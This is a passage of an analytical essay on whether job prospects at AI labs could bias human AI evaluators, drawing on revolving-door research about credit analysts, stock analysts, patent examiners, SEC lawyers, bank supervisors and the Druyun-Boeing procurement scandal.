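Suppose Ruth, the invented evaluator who tested whether a model could break into company networks, would earn $400,000 a year more at the lab than elsewhere for four years, a total gain of $1.6 million. Softening her report would raise her chance of getting the job by 2 percentage points, which is worth $32,000 on average. It would also carry a 5% chance of exposure, which would cost her $500,000, for an average loss of $25,000. Ruth therefore gains by softening the report only if her personal cost of dishonesty is less than the $7,000 difference.

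Small changes would reverse the result. If softening raised Ruth's chance of a job by 1.5 points instead of 2, it would be worth $24,000, and she would do better to be honest even if she had no conscience. The same would be true if the chance of exposure were 7% instead of 5%. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on hiring or the chance of exposure for AI evaluators, so the condition can't show whether softening pays at METR or AISI. But with a pay gap this large, Ruth could be tempted by an effect on hiring too small for her or a researcher to detect.

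In the skill account, softening makes Ruth look less capable. If it lowers her chance of getting the job by 2 percentage points, she loses $32,000 in expected pay as well as the $25,000 from possible exposure, for a total of $57,000, not counting any guilt. Higher lab salaries therefore give her more reason to be honest in the skill account, but more reason to soften in the exchange account.

The condition describes someone who weighs costs and benefits, and an unconscious bias could affect Ruth's report even if softening it didn't pay.

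### What each account predicts in career data

The two accounts lead to different expectations about the records of people who later change jobs:

| | Exchange account | Skill account |
|---|---|---|
| Which findings change | Those about the future employer, or about firms that might hire the evaluator | Those about every firm the evaluator judges |
| How they change | They become milder than the evidence warrants | They become more accurate, and perhaps tougher |
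| When they change | As a job with a particular firm becomes a realistic prospect | As jobs open up and the evaluator has more reason to show skill |
| Whom firms hire | Evaluators who were lenient towards them | Evaluators with the best overall records |

The clearest sign that an evaluator traded leniency for a job would be leniency towards only the lab that later hired them. But two years before a move, an evaluator may not know which lab will make an offer, and might soften findings about all of them. Comparing the future employer with other labs would then show no difference, so a researcher would also need to compare the evaluator with colleagues who judged the same models and had no interest in working at a lab.

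The timing of an evaluator's leniency can help show whether it was traded for a job or had another motive. An evaluator who is trading leniency for a job has the most reason to be lenient before the lab decides whom to hire, and less reason after a firm offer, although the lab might still withdraw the offer. If the evaluator became lenient only after accepting, that would look more like loyalty to a new employer. Leniency that had stayed the same for ten years would look more like a sincere opinion.

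The skill account is also hard to test, because the accurate evaluators whom labs hire may be cleverer than their colleagues and might have done equally good work with no lab job in prospect. Kempf derived a more specific prediction from the skill account for rating analysts, that those most likely to move should do better work when banks are about to hire more people. Under the exchange account, the prospect of more hiring should make those analysts more lenient towards the banks that are hiring.

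Both accounts can be true of the same person. An analyst might rate carefully in most cases to impress banks in general, but favour the one bank he or she hopes to join. Kempf's data on analysts at Moody's, a rating agency, fit this pattern. Detecting both effects requires measuring analysts' average accuracy as well as their treatment of future employers.

Researchers also need some way to check later which findings were right. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a mild report was softened, or whether a harsh one was accurate or exaggerated to impress, as could happen in Che's model.

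### Which account fits AI better

The small number of frontier labs makes the exchange account more plausible. Evaluators know which companies might hire them and deal with the same ones repeatedly, as De Chiara and Schwarz's model requires. A lab that plans to release models for many years also has reason to care how future evaluators behave, and one more salary would cost it little.

Evaluators can learn that leniency helps them get lab jobs only if they see lenient colleagues get hired. So few moves from evaluation organisations to labs are publicly known that labs can hardly have an established custom of hiring lenient evaluators. Evaluators might still believe that such a custom exists and act on that belief.

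The exchange account is also more likely to hold when outsiders can't check the findings, because exposure is then less likely. If much of the evidence is confidential, Ruth's chance of exposure might be closer to 1% than 5%. Her average loss would then fall from $25,000 to $5,000, and softening would leave her better off unless her personal cost of dishonesty was above $27,000.

Labs' hiring needs strongly support the skill account. Finding flaws that a lab's own safety team missed is an obviously useful skill. The lab can also judge that skill better than the public can, because it has the model and the internal records.

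But the skill account gives an evaluator a reason to find problems, not necessarily to publish them. Ruth could tell the lab that the model can manage fourteen break-ins with more attempts, but publish only the result of nine. The lab would see how skilled she was and also get a mild public report. This may be the most worrying possibility for AI, because the evaluator would benefit from both skill and leniency. An evaluator who impresses a lab may not have been as frank with the public.

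Competition between labs could have the opposite effect. Suppose that softening her report on one lab raises Ruth's chance of a job there by 2 percentage points, but makes her look less capable to three rival labs and lowers her chance at each by 1 point. If all four labs would pay the same, softening the report lowers her overall chance of a lab job by about 1 point and her expected pay by roughly $16,000.

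Competition between labs may not keep evaluators accurate, though. A lab might welcome criticism of a competitor even if it was unfair, which would tempt an evaluator to exaggerate. All the labs might dislike a finding that applied to every frontier model, especially one that strengthened the case for strict regulation, so an evaluator couldn't count on a rival lab to reward it.

The balance between the incentive to soften findings and the incentive to show skill probably differs between kinds of work. A doctoral student who publishes a test of a publicly available model usually has to describe the method. Other researchers can then repeat the test, which makes softening the findings risky, and every lab can see how good the work is. An embedded evaluator who studies one lab's confidential records has a much smaller audience. That lab may be the only possible employer able to judge the work,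 and it also has the most to gain from a mild report.

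## Credit analysts who went to work for the firms they rated

Credit ratings are one of the few good ways to test these predictions. Agencies have published many thousands of ratings, and later events show which were badly wrong. Many of the analysts who made these ratings went on to work for banks or for companies they had rated.

A credit rating is an opinion about repayment, not a guarantee of payment or a recommendation to buy, as *Efficiency and credit ratings* (2015) points out. Moody's, the oldest agency, began by rating railway companies in 1909. Its scale has 21 grades, from Aaa, the safest, down to C, and the gap between neighbouring grades is called a notch.

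An AI evaluation resembles a credit rating in that an expert judges a firm's product, partly from information the firm supplies, and outsiders rely on the result because they can't easily do the work themselves. Writers on AI oversight have used credit rating agencies as a warning. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes how the agencies avoided liability for bad ratings by persuading American courts to treat them as mere opinions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares evaluators that depend on revenue from AI companies with the agencies before 2008, which took payment from the firms whose debt they rated. These concerns are about the agencies as businesses, but economists have also studied individual analysts' career hopes.

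Those hopes could affect a rating only if an individual analyst has some say in it, and at Moody's a committee makes the final decision. But the lead analyst meets the client, interprets the information, proposes and defends a rating, and helps choose the committee. Fracassi, Petry and Tate (2016) compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same firm at the same time, and found that some analysts were systematically optimistic and others pessimistic. According to Kempf, they attributed 30% of the variation in a firm's ratings to individual analysts. Analysts evidently have considerable discretion despite the committee.

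### Kinder ratings for a future employer

*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. It used job moves that agencies have had to disclose since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the US financial reform law passed after the 2008 crisis.

An analyst might raise a company's rating shortly before joining it because the company has become safer. To allow for this, Cornaggia and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in the analyst's rating with the change in other agencies' ratings of the same company over the same period. In an invented example, an analyst raises a company's rating by two notches in the year before joining it, while another agency raises its rating by one. Real improvement in the company should affect both ratings, so only the extra notch counts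 as inflation. If the other agency had always been a little harsher, that constant gap would cancel out.

They found that departing analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs. Kempf, describing the same results, places the bias in the last few quarters before the move. There was no evidence that these analysts inflated the ratings of the other firms they covered. An analyst who had become more generous overall, or wanted to please companies in general, would probably have raised those ratings too.

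The higher ratings are unlikely to reflect analysts' superior knowledge of the companies they later joined. An analyst who knew a company unusually well might correctly see that it was safer than other agencies thought, and might want to work there for that reason, but the higher rating should then have been a better guide to the company's finances. Cornaggia and colleagues checked this against market-based measures of the companies' credit quality and found that the inflated ratings had become less informative. However, an analyst who sincerely overrated a favourite company would produce much the same pattern.

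The result is strong evidence of bias among analysts who moved to a company they rated. It doesn't show how the prospect of a job affected the rest of an agency's staff, including analysts who hoped to move but never did. It also doesn't show whether the analysts who moved were otherwise good at their work.

### Better ratings overall

Kempf studied that last question using a broader sample of 24,406 ratings that Moody's gave to securitised debt issued in the United States between 2000 and 2009. To create such debt, a bank pools loans, such as mortgages or student loans, and sells investors claims on the repayments. The ratings covered about $2.7 trillion of securities, at least 40% of the market.

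Moody's names the responsible analysts in its press releases, and Kempf traced the careers of 245 of the 268 she found, mostly through LinkedIn. According to ProMarket's report on her 2017 working paper, 67 joined one of twenty major investment banks, 94 left for other employers, and 84 still worked at Moody's in December 2015. The banks could pay far more. Kempf had no salary data, but she quotes a New York Times report that firms like Goldman Sachs offered agency staff million-dollar packages at the height of the mortgage boom.

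An analyst's accuracy is hard to judge by counting defaults, because few securities default and each analyst rates a limited number. Kempf instead measured the number of notches between a security's first rating and its rating three years later. A separate surveillance team at Moody's made the later changes, so the original analysts couldn't cover up their own mistakes. The average difference was 2.69 notches, though for at least half of the ratings it was zero.

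She then compared analysts who had rated debt backed by the same type of loan in the same half-year, adjusting for the size and riskiness of the deals. The banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts. An analyst's chance of joining a bank by the end of the next half-year was 7% on average, and it was 1.1 percentage points higher for each notch less of correction that the analyst's ratings needed.

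Kempf's headline figure is that an analyst who is one standard deviation more accurate is 78% more likely to be hired. A standard deviation, which measures how widely values are spread, is almost five notches here, but the most accurate quarter of analysts were better than the least accurate quarter by only a little over three. A three-notch gap goes with a rise of about 3.3 percentage points, or 47%, in the chance of being hired. That is still a large effect, and perhaps a fairer picture of the difference between a good analyst and a poor one.

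The pattern also held when Kempf measured accuracy by investors' actual losses, which the surveillance team couldn't influence, although the evidence was weaker for losses over three years than over five. The pattern disappeared among ratings from 2010 to 2012. Kempf suggests that Dodd-Frank, or the public criticism of such moves, may have weakened analysts' incentives, but banks issued so little of this debt in those years that the comparison provides little evidence.

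### Did the hope of a job make analysts work harder?

To separate talent from incentive, Kempf looked for events that changed an analyst's chance of being hired without changing the analyst, and found two.

Kempf found 18 cases in which a bank entered a new part of the market. When a bank first began selling securities backed by student loans, for example, analysts who rated student-loan debt could expect more job openings, while those who rated car-loan debt could not. More analysts did leave for banks after these entries. In the half-year when an entry was announced and the half-year after it, the affected analysts' ratings became about one notch more accurate relative to those of other analysts.

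The improvement was concentrated among the analysts most likely to move to a bank, such as those with less work experience and no graduate degree. Those least likely to move showed no significant change. The improvement therefore probably didn't come from a new bank bringing deals that were easier to rate, since that should have helped everyone who rated that type of debt.

The other event was the departure of people who had started at Moody's in the same year as the analyst but rated different types of securities. If several of them left for banks, the analyst became more likely to do so too. Since they rated other products, their leaving shouldn't have made rating any easier for the analyst. But the departures might have affected the analyst in other ways, for example by making a colleague more ambitious within Moody's, so this test is somewhat less convincing than the first.

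In her 2020 article in the Journal of Financial Economics, Kempf used both events to estimate the effect of incentives. A one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of being hired by a bank improved accuracy by 38% to 44%. She wrote that, as far as she knew, these were the first estimates of how much the revolving door motivates people. They support the skill account much better than the fact that banks hired good analysts does.

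### The exception in Kempf's data

However, Kempf reported in her December 2016 draft that the analysts who later joined banks did worse during their last year at Moody's on securities sold by their future employers. She considered this consistent with the bias that Cornaggia and colleagues had found in ratings of companies.

Her May 2017 draft examined whom the banks hired. She called a rating optimistic if it was higher than the average from the two other large agencies, S&P and Fitch. Rating a particular bank's deal optimistically raised the chance that the bank would hire the analyst soon afterwards, but optimism in general didn't improve an analyst's prospects.

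Kempf regards this effect as modest, because a given difference in optimism mattered about a quarter as much as a comparable difference in overall accuracy. But an analyst can be accurate overall and still favour one bank. Favouring a bank takes only one generous rating, which is much less effort than the months of careful work on every deal that accuracy requires, so even a small reward may make it worthwhile.

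She also argues that such cases were too rare to do much damage. Less than 10% of the securities that departing analysts rated came from their future employers. Half of the analysts who joined a bank had rated its securities at some point, but only 14 of them, about a fifth, had done so in their last year at Moody's.

Past employment seems to have mattered less. According to ProMarket, 52 of the analysts had worked at investment banks before joining Moody's, and Kempf found that their ratings were not very different from their colleagues'.

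### Inflated ratings for firms that employ former analysts

*Revolving Rating Analysts and Ratings of Mortgage-Backed and Asset-Backed Securities*, by Jiang, Wang and Wang, appears to contradict Kempf. It covers the same kind of debt and also uses LinkedIn profiles, but finds that the more former rating analysts an issuer employed, the more likely its new securities were to have inflated ratings, compared with other securities of the same grade. The link was stronger for complex deals and when the former analysts were more senior. Investors didn't recognize the inflation, at least for securities rated AAA, the top grade.

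But these analysts had already moved. Someone who has rated mortgage securities for years knows how to design one that barely earns the top grade, and that knowledge is most useful for complicated deals. Jiang, Wang and Wang suggest this expertise may have played a part. Former analysts might also have influenced their old colleagues at the agency. In either case, an issuer could have got inflated ratings from agency staff who did not want to leave.

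The prospect of a job could still contribute to inflated ratings. Analysts who remained at the agency might have noticed which issuers hired people like them and treated those issuers gently, as De Chiara and Schwarz's model would predict. But former analysts' expertise or influence could also explain the association between their employment and inflated ratings, so it is weak evidence about how analysts judge issuers before they move. An AI lab that hires evaluators could likewise learn from them how to pass their tests, but that would be a different problem from evaluators going easy on a lab because they hope to work there.

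### The same question about shares

Equity analysts study companies for investors who buy shares. They forecast profits, set share price targets and recommend whether to buy or sell. The companies they cover often hire them.

*The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (Lourie, 2019) examined reports that sell-side analysts wrote in the year before they joined a company they covered. These analysts were more optimistic than others about the company that hired them and more pessimistic about companies that didn't. The bias appeared in their profit forecasts, price targets and recommendations.

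Lourie thinks the results suggest a strategy for winning favour, but says more innocent explanations remain possible. An analyst who sincerely believes that one company has the best prospects in its industry would recommend its shares, mark down its competitors and be glad to work there. The evidence on credit ratings is a little stronger here because Cornaggia and colleagues showed that the inflated ratings had become less informative.

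Unlike the stock analysts, who were pessimistic about other companies, the credit analysts treated them normally. Stock analysts may have more reason to be pessimistic, because investors often choose between competitors and a harsh report on one can make another look better.

Lourie, like Cornaggia and colleagues, studied only people who got the job. Kempf mentions an exception, a study by Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2015) of analysts who forecast banks' profits. The analysts' forecasts tended to be optimistic early in the year and pessimistic at the end, especially for banks that might later employ them. This pattern helps a bank because early optimism can support its share price, and a low final forecast is easy to beat. The analysts had a reason to forecast this way even without a job offer or a vacancy.

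### How both results can be true

The four main studies measured different things:

| Study | Judgements examined | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornaggia and colleagues | Ratings of companies by analysts who later joined them | Other agencies' ratings | Inflated before the move, but only for the future employer |
| Kempf | Ratings of securitised debt by Moody's analysts, whether or not they left | Moody's own later corrections | Banks hired the more accurate analysts, who did worse on the future employer's deals in their last year |
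| Jiang, Wang and Wang | New securities from issuers that employed former analysts | Other securities with similar ratings | More inflation where issuers employed more former analysts |
| Lourie | Reports on companies by stock analysts in the year before a move | Other analysts' reports | Too kind to the future employer and too harsh on others |

The simplest reading is that the hope of moving made analysts better at most of their work but biased in favour of the firm they were about to join. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an analyst rates 100 securities, eight of them for a future employer. The typical colleague's ratings are off by an average of 2.7 notches. This analyst's are off by an average of 2.0 notches on the 92 unrelated securities and 4.0 on the other eight, always in that employer's favour. The analyst's overall average is 2.16 notches, which is still better than the colleague's.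 The same analyst would therefore look skilled in a study of all 100 ratings and biased in a study of only the eight.

Kempf found both effects in one market, at one agency and in one period, so differences of market or date between the studies aren't needed to explain why the two effects can coexist. Those differences may well change the size of each effect, though. Kempf studied mortgage securities, while Cornaggia and colleagues studied companies' ordinary bonds, using disclosures that came after the decade Kempf covered.

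Kempf's main measure counts a rating three notches too harsh as equally bad as one three notches too generous, so it can detect favouritism only if favouritism makes the errors larger. Comparing a firm's ratings across agencies can show that one agency is more generous than the others, but not that every agency is too generous to that firm.

Kempf's comparison between colleagues has a similar limit, because it cannot detect a fault that all of Moody's analysts shared. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crash for the American government, called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction." Kempf thinks individual analysts' job hopes were probably not a major cause of those failures, and points to research on the agencies' own commercial interests. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes research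 finding that securitised debt brought Moody's more revenue than any other type between 2000 and 2008, and defaulted far more often than other debt with comparable ratings. Public bonds consistently earned the agency the least and defaulted much less often.

So the analysts whom banks hired were good by the standards of an agency that was often badly wrong. Evaluators can do better than their colleagues and still mislead the public. This doesn't undermine Kempf's finding about incentives, since her analysts improved when jobs became available.

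### From bonds to AI models

The findings about credit analysts' behavior apply to AI evaluators more easily than the methods used to study it. The credit studies make it plausible that the prospect of a lab job would distort an evaluator's report on one particular lab while leaving most of their work unharmed, or even improving it.

Distortion would be much harder to detect in AI evaluations than in credit ratings. Each rating is only a statement about probability, but a borrower either repays or defaults, so the record over many bonds shows whether the ratings were accurate. If a grade is supposed to mean a 1% chance of default, about ten of a thousand such bonds should fail, and a hundred failures would show that the grade was too generous. Kempf had roughly 100 ratings for every analyst. An AI evaluator may contribute to only a few reports a year. If one of them puts the chance that a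 model will cause a catastrophe at 1%, several years without a catastrophe would be almost as likely if the true figure were 3%.

Some AI findings are easier to check. If Ruth reports that a model broke into nine networks out of forty, another team with access to the same model can repeat her test with more attempts and find fourteen. That team would be doing the job of Moody's surveillance analysts. But if she writes that a lab's safeguards are "probably adequate", nobody can rerun a test later to check whether they were adequate at the time.

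AI evaluation also lacks a good equivalent of the benchmark that Cornaggia and colleagues used. Several agencies rate the same company on similar scales, so researchers can check whether a departing analyst's ratings are more generous than those of other agencies. METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio may all examine the same model, but they mostly test it for different dangers, so a mild report from one doesn't conflict with a severe report from another. A similar comparison would require two evaluators to answer the same question about the same model.

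Rating agencies may face little discipline even when their errors are clear. Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, argues that the major agencies remained hugely profitable after the financial crisis while their ratings provided little or no valuable information. If so, the agencies suffered fairly little for mistakes that everyone could see, and AI evaluators' mistakes are likely to be less visible.

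The reassuring half of Kempf's results may not hold for AI. She told ProMarket's readers that it depends on how visible each person's performance is, how much individual reputation matters and how much skill the hiring firms need. Labs need skill, and those that work closely with an evaluator can see it. But Moody's press releases name two analysts for each rating, usually a junior and a senior one, whereas an AI evaluation may be the work of a whole team, so a lab that hasn't worked with the team's members may not know whom to credit.

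The other reason is the number of possible employers. Banks that an analyst wasn't rating were almost four times as likely to hire that analyst in the near future as banks the analyst was rating, and Kempf's argument that favouritism did little harm relies heavily on this. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and an organisation like METR works with several of them. An evaluator who leaves for a lab will often have judged it recently, so this conflict could be the usual case in AI, though it was an exception at Moody's.

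The harm may not average out either. An investor who holds hundreds of bonds can tolerate eight generous ratings in a hundred if the other ninety-two are unusually accurate. But if an evaluator softens the one report that should have delayed a dangerous model, careful work on every other model won't make up for it.

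## Government officials who went to work for the firms they oversaw

Credit rating analysts work for private companies, which can lose customers if their ratings are poor. Government agencies have no competitors, so their officials may find it easier to do a favour for a future employer, but officials also swear to serve the public and can go to prison for abusing their position. Researchers have looked for such favours among patent examiners, securities lawyers and bank supervisors, and one senior defence official admitted doing them after her conviction.

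### Patent examiners

An examiner at the United States Patent and Trademark Office decides whether an inventor gets a patent, the right to stop other people from using an invention for some years. Most inventors pay a law firm to write the application and argue with the examiner. These firms like to hire former examiners, and some advertise how many they employ. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 a year, but one with a law degree can earn as much as $160,000 to start at a law firm.

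*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million patent decisions from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who made them and the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners who later joined these firms had handled about 7% of the applications.

Patents suit this kind of study unusually well. Each examiner works mostly alone. A supervisor has to approve the result, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe that approval as mostly a "rubber stamp". The office sends each application to a group of specialists and assigns it within the group more or less at random, so an examiner can't pick out the easy applications from a favourite firm. The examiner and the law firm also know each other's names, which appear on the cover sheet of every letter. When Google applied to patent its PageRank search method in 1998, the cover sheet named the law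 firm, Harrity & Snyder, but not Google.

Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners were about 8.5 percentage points more likely to approve applications from a law firm that later hired them. An examiner who would normally approve 67 of every 100 applications would approve about 75 of every 100 from the future employer. They adjusted for each examiner's usual grant rate and each firm's usual success, because some examiners are generous to everyone and some firms write better applications.

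The favoured patents were also broader. Examiners usually make applicants narrow their claims by adding qualifying words, and applicants add about 65 words on average to the shortest independent claim. Firms that later hired the examiner added 12 to 14 fewer, though errors in the data on claims make this result less reliable than the one on grants.

The favoured patents seem to have been worse, too. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often than they cited other patents. Citations are a crude measure of an invention's quality, but if the future employers had simply been sending in better inventions, their patents should have been cited more.

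### Firms that might have hired them

Tabakovic and Wollmann also asked whether examiners favoured firms that they might have joined but never did. They used geography as a sign of where each examiner hoped to work. Surveys suggest that, for a given type of work, people care more about an employer's location than about anything else. An examiner who joined a law firm in Chicago probably preferred Chicago to New York, and would probably have considered other law firms there.

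Patent examiners who later joined a firm also had grant rates about 5 percentage points higher for other firms in its ZIP code, and 2.3 points higher for firms elsewhere in its city. The increase for firms in the same ZIP code was more than half as large as the increase for the firm that hired the examiner.

This is probably the best evidence from any profession that a job someone merely hopes for can bias their judgement. Most of the studies of rating and stock analysts could detect bias only towards the firm that hired the analyst, and that bias might have begun after job talks started. The neighbouring law firms never hired the examiner, and although a few may have held interviews, it's hard to believe that most did. An examiner who wants to live in Chicago has a reason not to annoy any patent firm there, and can act on it years before the first conversation about a job.

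One objection is that some examiners may have happened to receive good applications from Chicago, come to think well of the firms there, and moved for that reason. The hope of a job would then be a result of their decisions rather than a cause.

Tabakovic and Wollmann collected data on where patent examiners had studied. Examiners who left the patent office tended to take jobs near their old universities, presumably because they had family and friends there. Before leaving, they had granted more patents to firms near those universities. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern, so loyalty to a home region is an unlikely explanation.

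Examiners' extra leniency towards future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years when private employers were adding many jobs, compared with 7.4 points in weak years. Sincere respect for a law firm is unlikely to explain this difference, because it shouldn't depend on the job market.

Even without a corrupt bargain, an examiner may not want to irritate someone they will soon ask for a job. These examiners were not bad at their work in general. Excluding patents granted to possible employers, the patents they granted attracted 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' did. Tabakovic and Wollmann are wary of reading much into that average, but it matches the pattern Kempf found among rating analysts.

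### Securities lawyers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices American financial markets, and many of its lawyers leave for private law firms. The evidence mostly suggests that the prospect of these jobs does not make them more lenient. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 196 were still at the SEC, 103 had joined law firms and 37 had gone elsewhere.

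They measured toughness by how much money the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. They didn't count victories, because 93% of the cases ended in a settlement, and a company may settle because the SEC has a strong case or because the SEC is asking for very little.

As a group, the lawyers who left for law firms differed little from the others. They obtained more money in the cases where the SEC collected any, but they were no more likely to bring about criminal proceedings or to charge the chief executive.

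The clearer difference was among lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. These lawyers had been tougher, even though such firms would seem to have the most to gain from a friendly official. A lawyer whose next firm was at the 75th percentile for this work had obtained 28% more money than one whose next firm was in the middle. The former's cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive.

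This fits the skill account, since a firm that fights the SEC wants people who know how the SEC wins. But deHaan and colleagues had no equivalent of the sudden job openings that Kempf used to separate talent from incentive. Their results held after they adjusted for education, experience and each lawyer's estimated likelihood of leaving. Talent that those measures miss could still explain some of the difference, so the prospect of a job might not have made anyone work harder.

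The 2015 published version of *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* keeps the general conclusion but notes two exceptions. First, a future job at a specialist defence firm was associated with fewer criminal proceedings among SEC lawyers based in Washington, who get more outside offers and work close to senior officials, than among those elsewhere. Second, the SEC collected less money when the defence firms in a case employed more of its former lawyers. This might reflect the skill or influence of lawyers who had already moved, so it is weak evidence about those who hoped to.

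There was also weak evidence that lawyers became more lenient before leaving the SEC. Those in their last year were less likely to charge a chief executive. But only 15 of the departing lawyers had cases both in that year and earlier, and comparing each of them with their own earlier record showed no clear change.

The results on securities lawyers and patent examiners seem to conflict because the two studies measured different things. None of the 336 lawyers joined a law firm they had litigated against, which isn't surprising, since such a move would look obviously suspicious. As a result, deHaan and colleagues could measure how tough the lawyers were in general, but not whether they favoured a future employer.

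The researchers also saw only the cases that the SEC chose to bring. Someone who wanted to protect a possible employer's client would be safest doing so early, by letting an investigation lapse, and the SEC doesn't disclose the investigations it drops. When The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC* reported an early version of the research, Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made much the same point. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation.

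deHaan and colleagues tried to get at this indirectly. When a scandal fills the newspapers, the SEC can hardly avoid bringing a case, so a lawyer who wanted to be lenient would have to do it through milder charges or penalties. They found no sign of that in the most heavily reported cases. It's a reasonable test but a weak one, because heavy publicity also makes leniency riskier. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive, which seems right if the question is whether they favour particular firms.

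### Bank supervisors

Outsiders know even less about what bank supervisors decide. Supervisors visit a bank, examine its records and give it a confidential rating from one to five. If they find problems at a bank in good standing, they usually address them through agreements that the public never sees. They do publish formal orders, but these mostly concern banks in serious trouble.

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi collected the CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for American bank regulators and compared their job moves with the number of severe public orders that their agencies issued in each state and year. They studied careers because they couldn't observe individual judgements.

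Slightly more supervisors left for the private sector when enforcement was harsh, whereas fewer should have left if they were trading leniency for jobs. Many more people also joined the regulators at those times. Lucca and colleagues prefer an explanation they call "regulatory schooling", in which people join an agency to learn rules that banks will later pay them to understand. This motive could also be harmful, because supervisors might come to favour needlessly complicated rules.

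I don't think this evidence does much to rule out favouritism. Suppose five of a state's 100 supervisors leave for banks in a normal year and six leave in a strict one. All six could have been the most lenient people in the office. Banks in trouble with their regulator might also need more former supervisors, whoever they are. Lucca and colleagues call the evidence "admittedly naïve" and say that it can't exclude distortions at a finer level. They also cite work by Agarwal and others (2014), which found that more state supervisors left for the private sector when they had given banks harsher ratings. This finding is more closely tied to supervisors' decisions, but it still doesn't show how a supervisor treated the bank that hired them.

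The CVs do show that supervisors were leaving sooner. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. Supervisors with advanced degrees stayed about two years less than others.

In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied former employees of regulators who were executives at financial firms between 2001 and 2015. In the quarter after a firm hired one, firm-specific swings in its share price fell by about 7.5% of their average size, and the firm relied less on debt. This suggests that firms were often hiring people who could help them control risk.

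*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* checked whether firms faced fewer enforcement actions or smaller fines in the two years before and after hiring a former regulator, and found little sign that they did. However, the study could count only public actions, and some of these executives may have left government long before the firm hired them. A supervisor who gave a bank a lenient rating of two instead of three and then took a mid-level job there wouldn't have appeared in the data. The data therefore support no more than the paper's conclusion that any trading of favours for jobs is "not flagrant".

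More recently, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang studied a wider group of federal regulators and found that those who move between government and industry issue more enforcement actions and apply rules more strictly than those who don't. This also supports the skill account. But like the SEC study, it doesn't rule out that an official could be strict with industry as a whole and lenient with one company.

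### Darleen Druyun and Boeing

The case of Darleen Druyun comes close to showing what an official was thinking, which statistical studies can't do. As the Air Force's senior career official for buying equipment, she oversaw negotiations in 2002 to lease 100 tanker aircraft from Boeing for about $20 billion. A court record from the U.S. Department of Justice (2004) gives an account, with dates, of how she arranged her next job during the negotiations. Michael Sears, Boeing's former chief financial officer, accepted the account as true when he pleaded guilty to helping her break conflict-of-interest law.

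On 13 August 2002, Druyun told Sears that she was thinking of retiring. He said he would like to talk about a job when the time was right, and she answered that she couldn't discuss one until she had finished certain work involving Boeing. Federal rules give a very similar answer as an example of already seeking employment.

She clearly understood how recusal worked, because on 26 August she formally withdrew from all matters involving Lockheed Martin, Boeing's main rival, with which she was also discussing a job. She didn't withdraw from matters involving Boeing. Instead her daughter, who worked there, began sending Sears encrypted emails about the position her mother wanted, and explained that her mother couldn't talk to him directly because of the tanker lease.

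Druyun and Sears met alone at Orlando airport on 17 October. She told him that she was still handling Boeing matters and that they shouldn't be discussing a job, but they went on to discuss the position, salary, signing bonus and start date. The next day, Sears told Boeing's most senior executives that he had held a "non-meeting". Five days after the Orlando meeting, Druyun attended a Pentagon meeting about the terms of the tanker deal and a fair price for the planes. She recused herself from Boeing matters on 5 November, ten days before she retired.

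Boeing paid Darleen Druyun $250,000 a year and a $50,000 signing bonus, more than double her Air Force pay, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. When newspapers began asking questions in 2003, she sent Sears an account that left out their Orlando meeting, and he agreed to support it.

Druyun pleaded guilty in April 2004 to the illegal job talks but insisted that she had never favoured Boeing. She changed her account after failing a lie-detector test that July. According to Government Executive's *Path to Perdition* (2004), she then admitted that she had favoured Boeing in four negotiations since 2000, agreed to a higher price for the tankers than she thought right, as a "parting gift", and given Boeing a European competitor's confidential prices. She also admitted altering a notebook to support her earlier story. A judge sentenced her to nine months in prison.

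Druyun's case doesn't isolate the influence of a future job. In 2000, at Druyun's request, Sears had helped her daughter and her daughter's boyfriend get jobs at Boeing. The U.S. Department of Justice later said she had admitted that both these favours and the job offer influenced her decisions. Gratitude for the favours may therefore have affected the earlier negotiations more than the hope of a job did. The tanker price is the strongest evidence of a future job's influence, because she described it as a way to please the company she was about to join.

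Even when investigators had the emails, the dates of the meetings and a guilty plea, Druyun had not admitted favouritism. If she hadn't taken the lie-detector test, the public might have learned that she broke a rule about job talks, but never that it had cost taxpayers money.

### Counting former defence officials

Druyun was one of many officials who moved from the Defense Department to its suppliers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has tried to count them. Its latest count seems to be *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021), which covers 14 large contractors. In 2019 they employed 1,718 former senior or procurement officials who had left the department since 2014. Raytheon had 315 of them and Boeing had 160.

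GAO had to match the department's personnel files with tax records to get these figures. The ten contractors that gave GAO data could identify only 816 such people, while the official records showed 1,149 at the same companies.

About 100,660 officials of these kinds left the department over the same six years, so the 1,718 who were working for the 14 contractors in 2019 made up less than 2% of them. That percentage doesn't measure how much the prospect of a job tempted officials, because it leaves out those who joined other contractors and includes people who may never have made a decision about the company that hired them.

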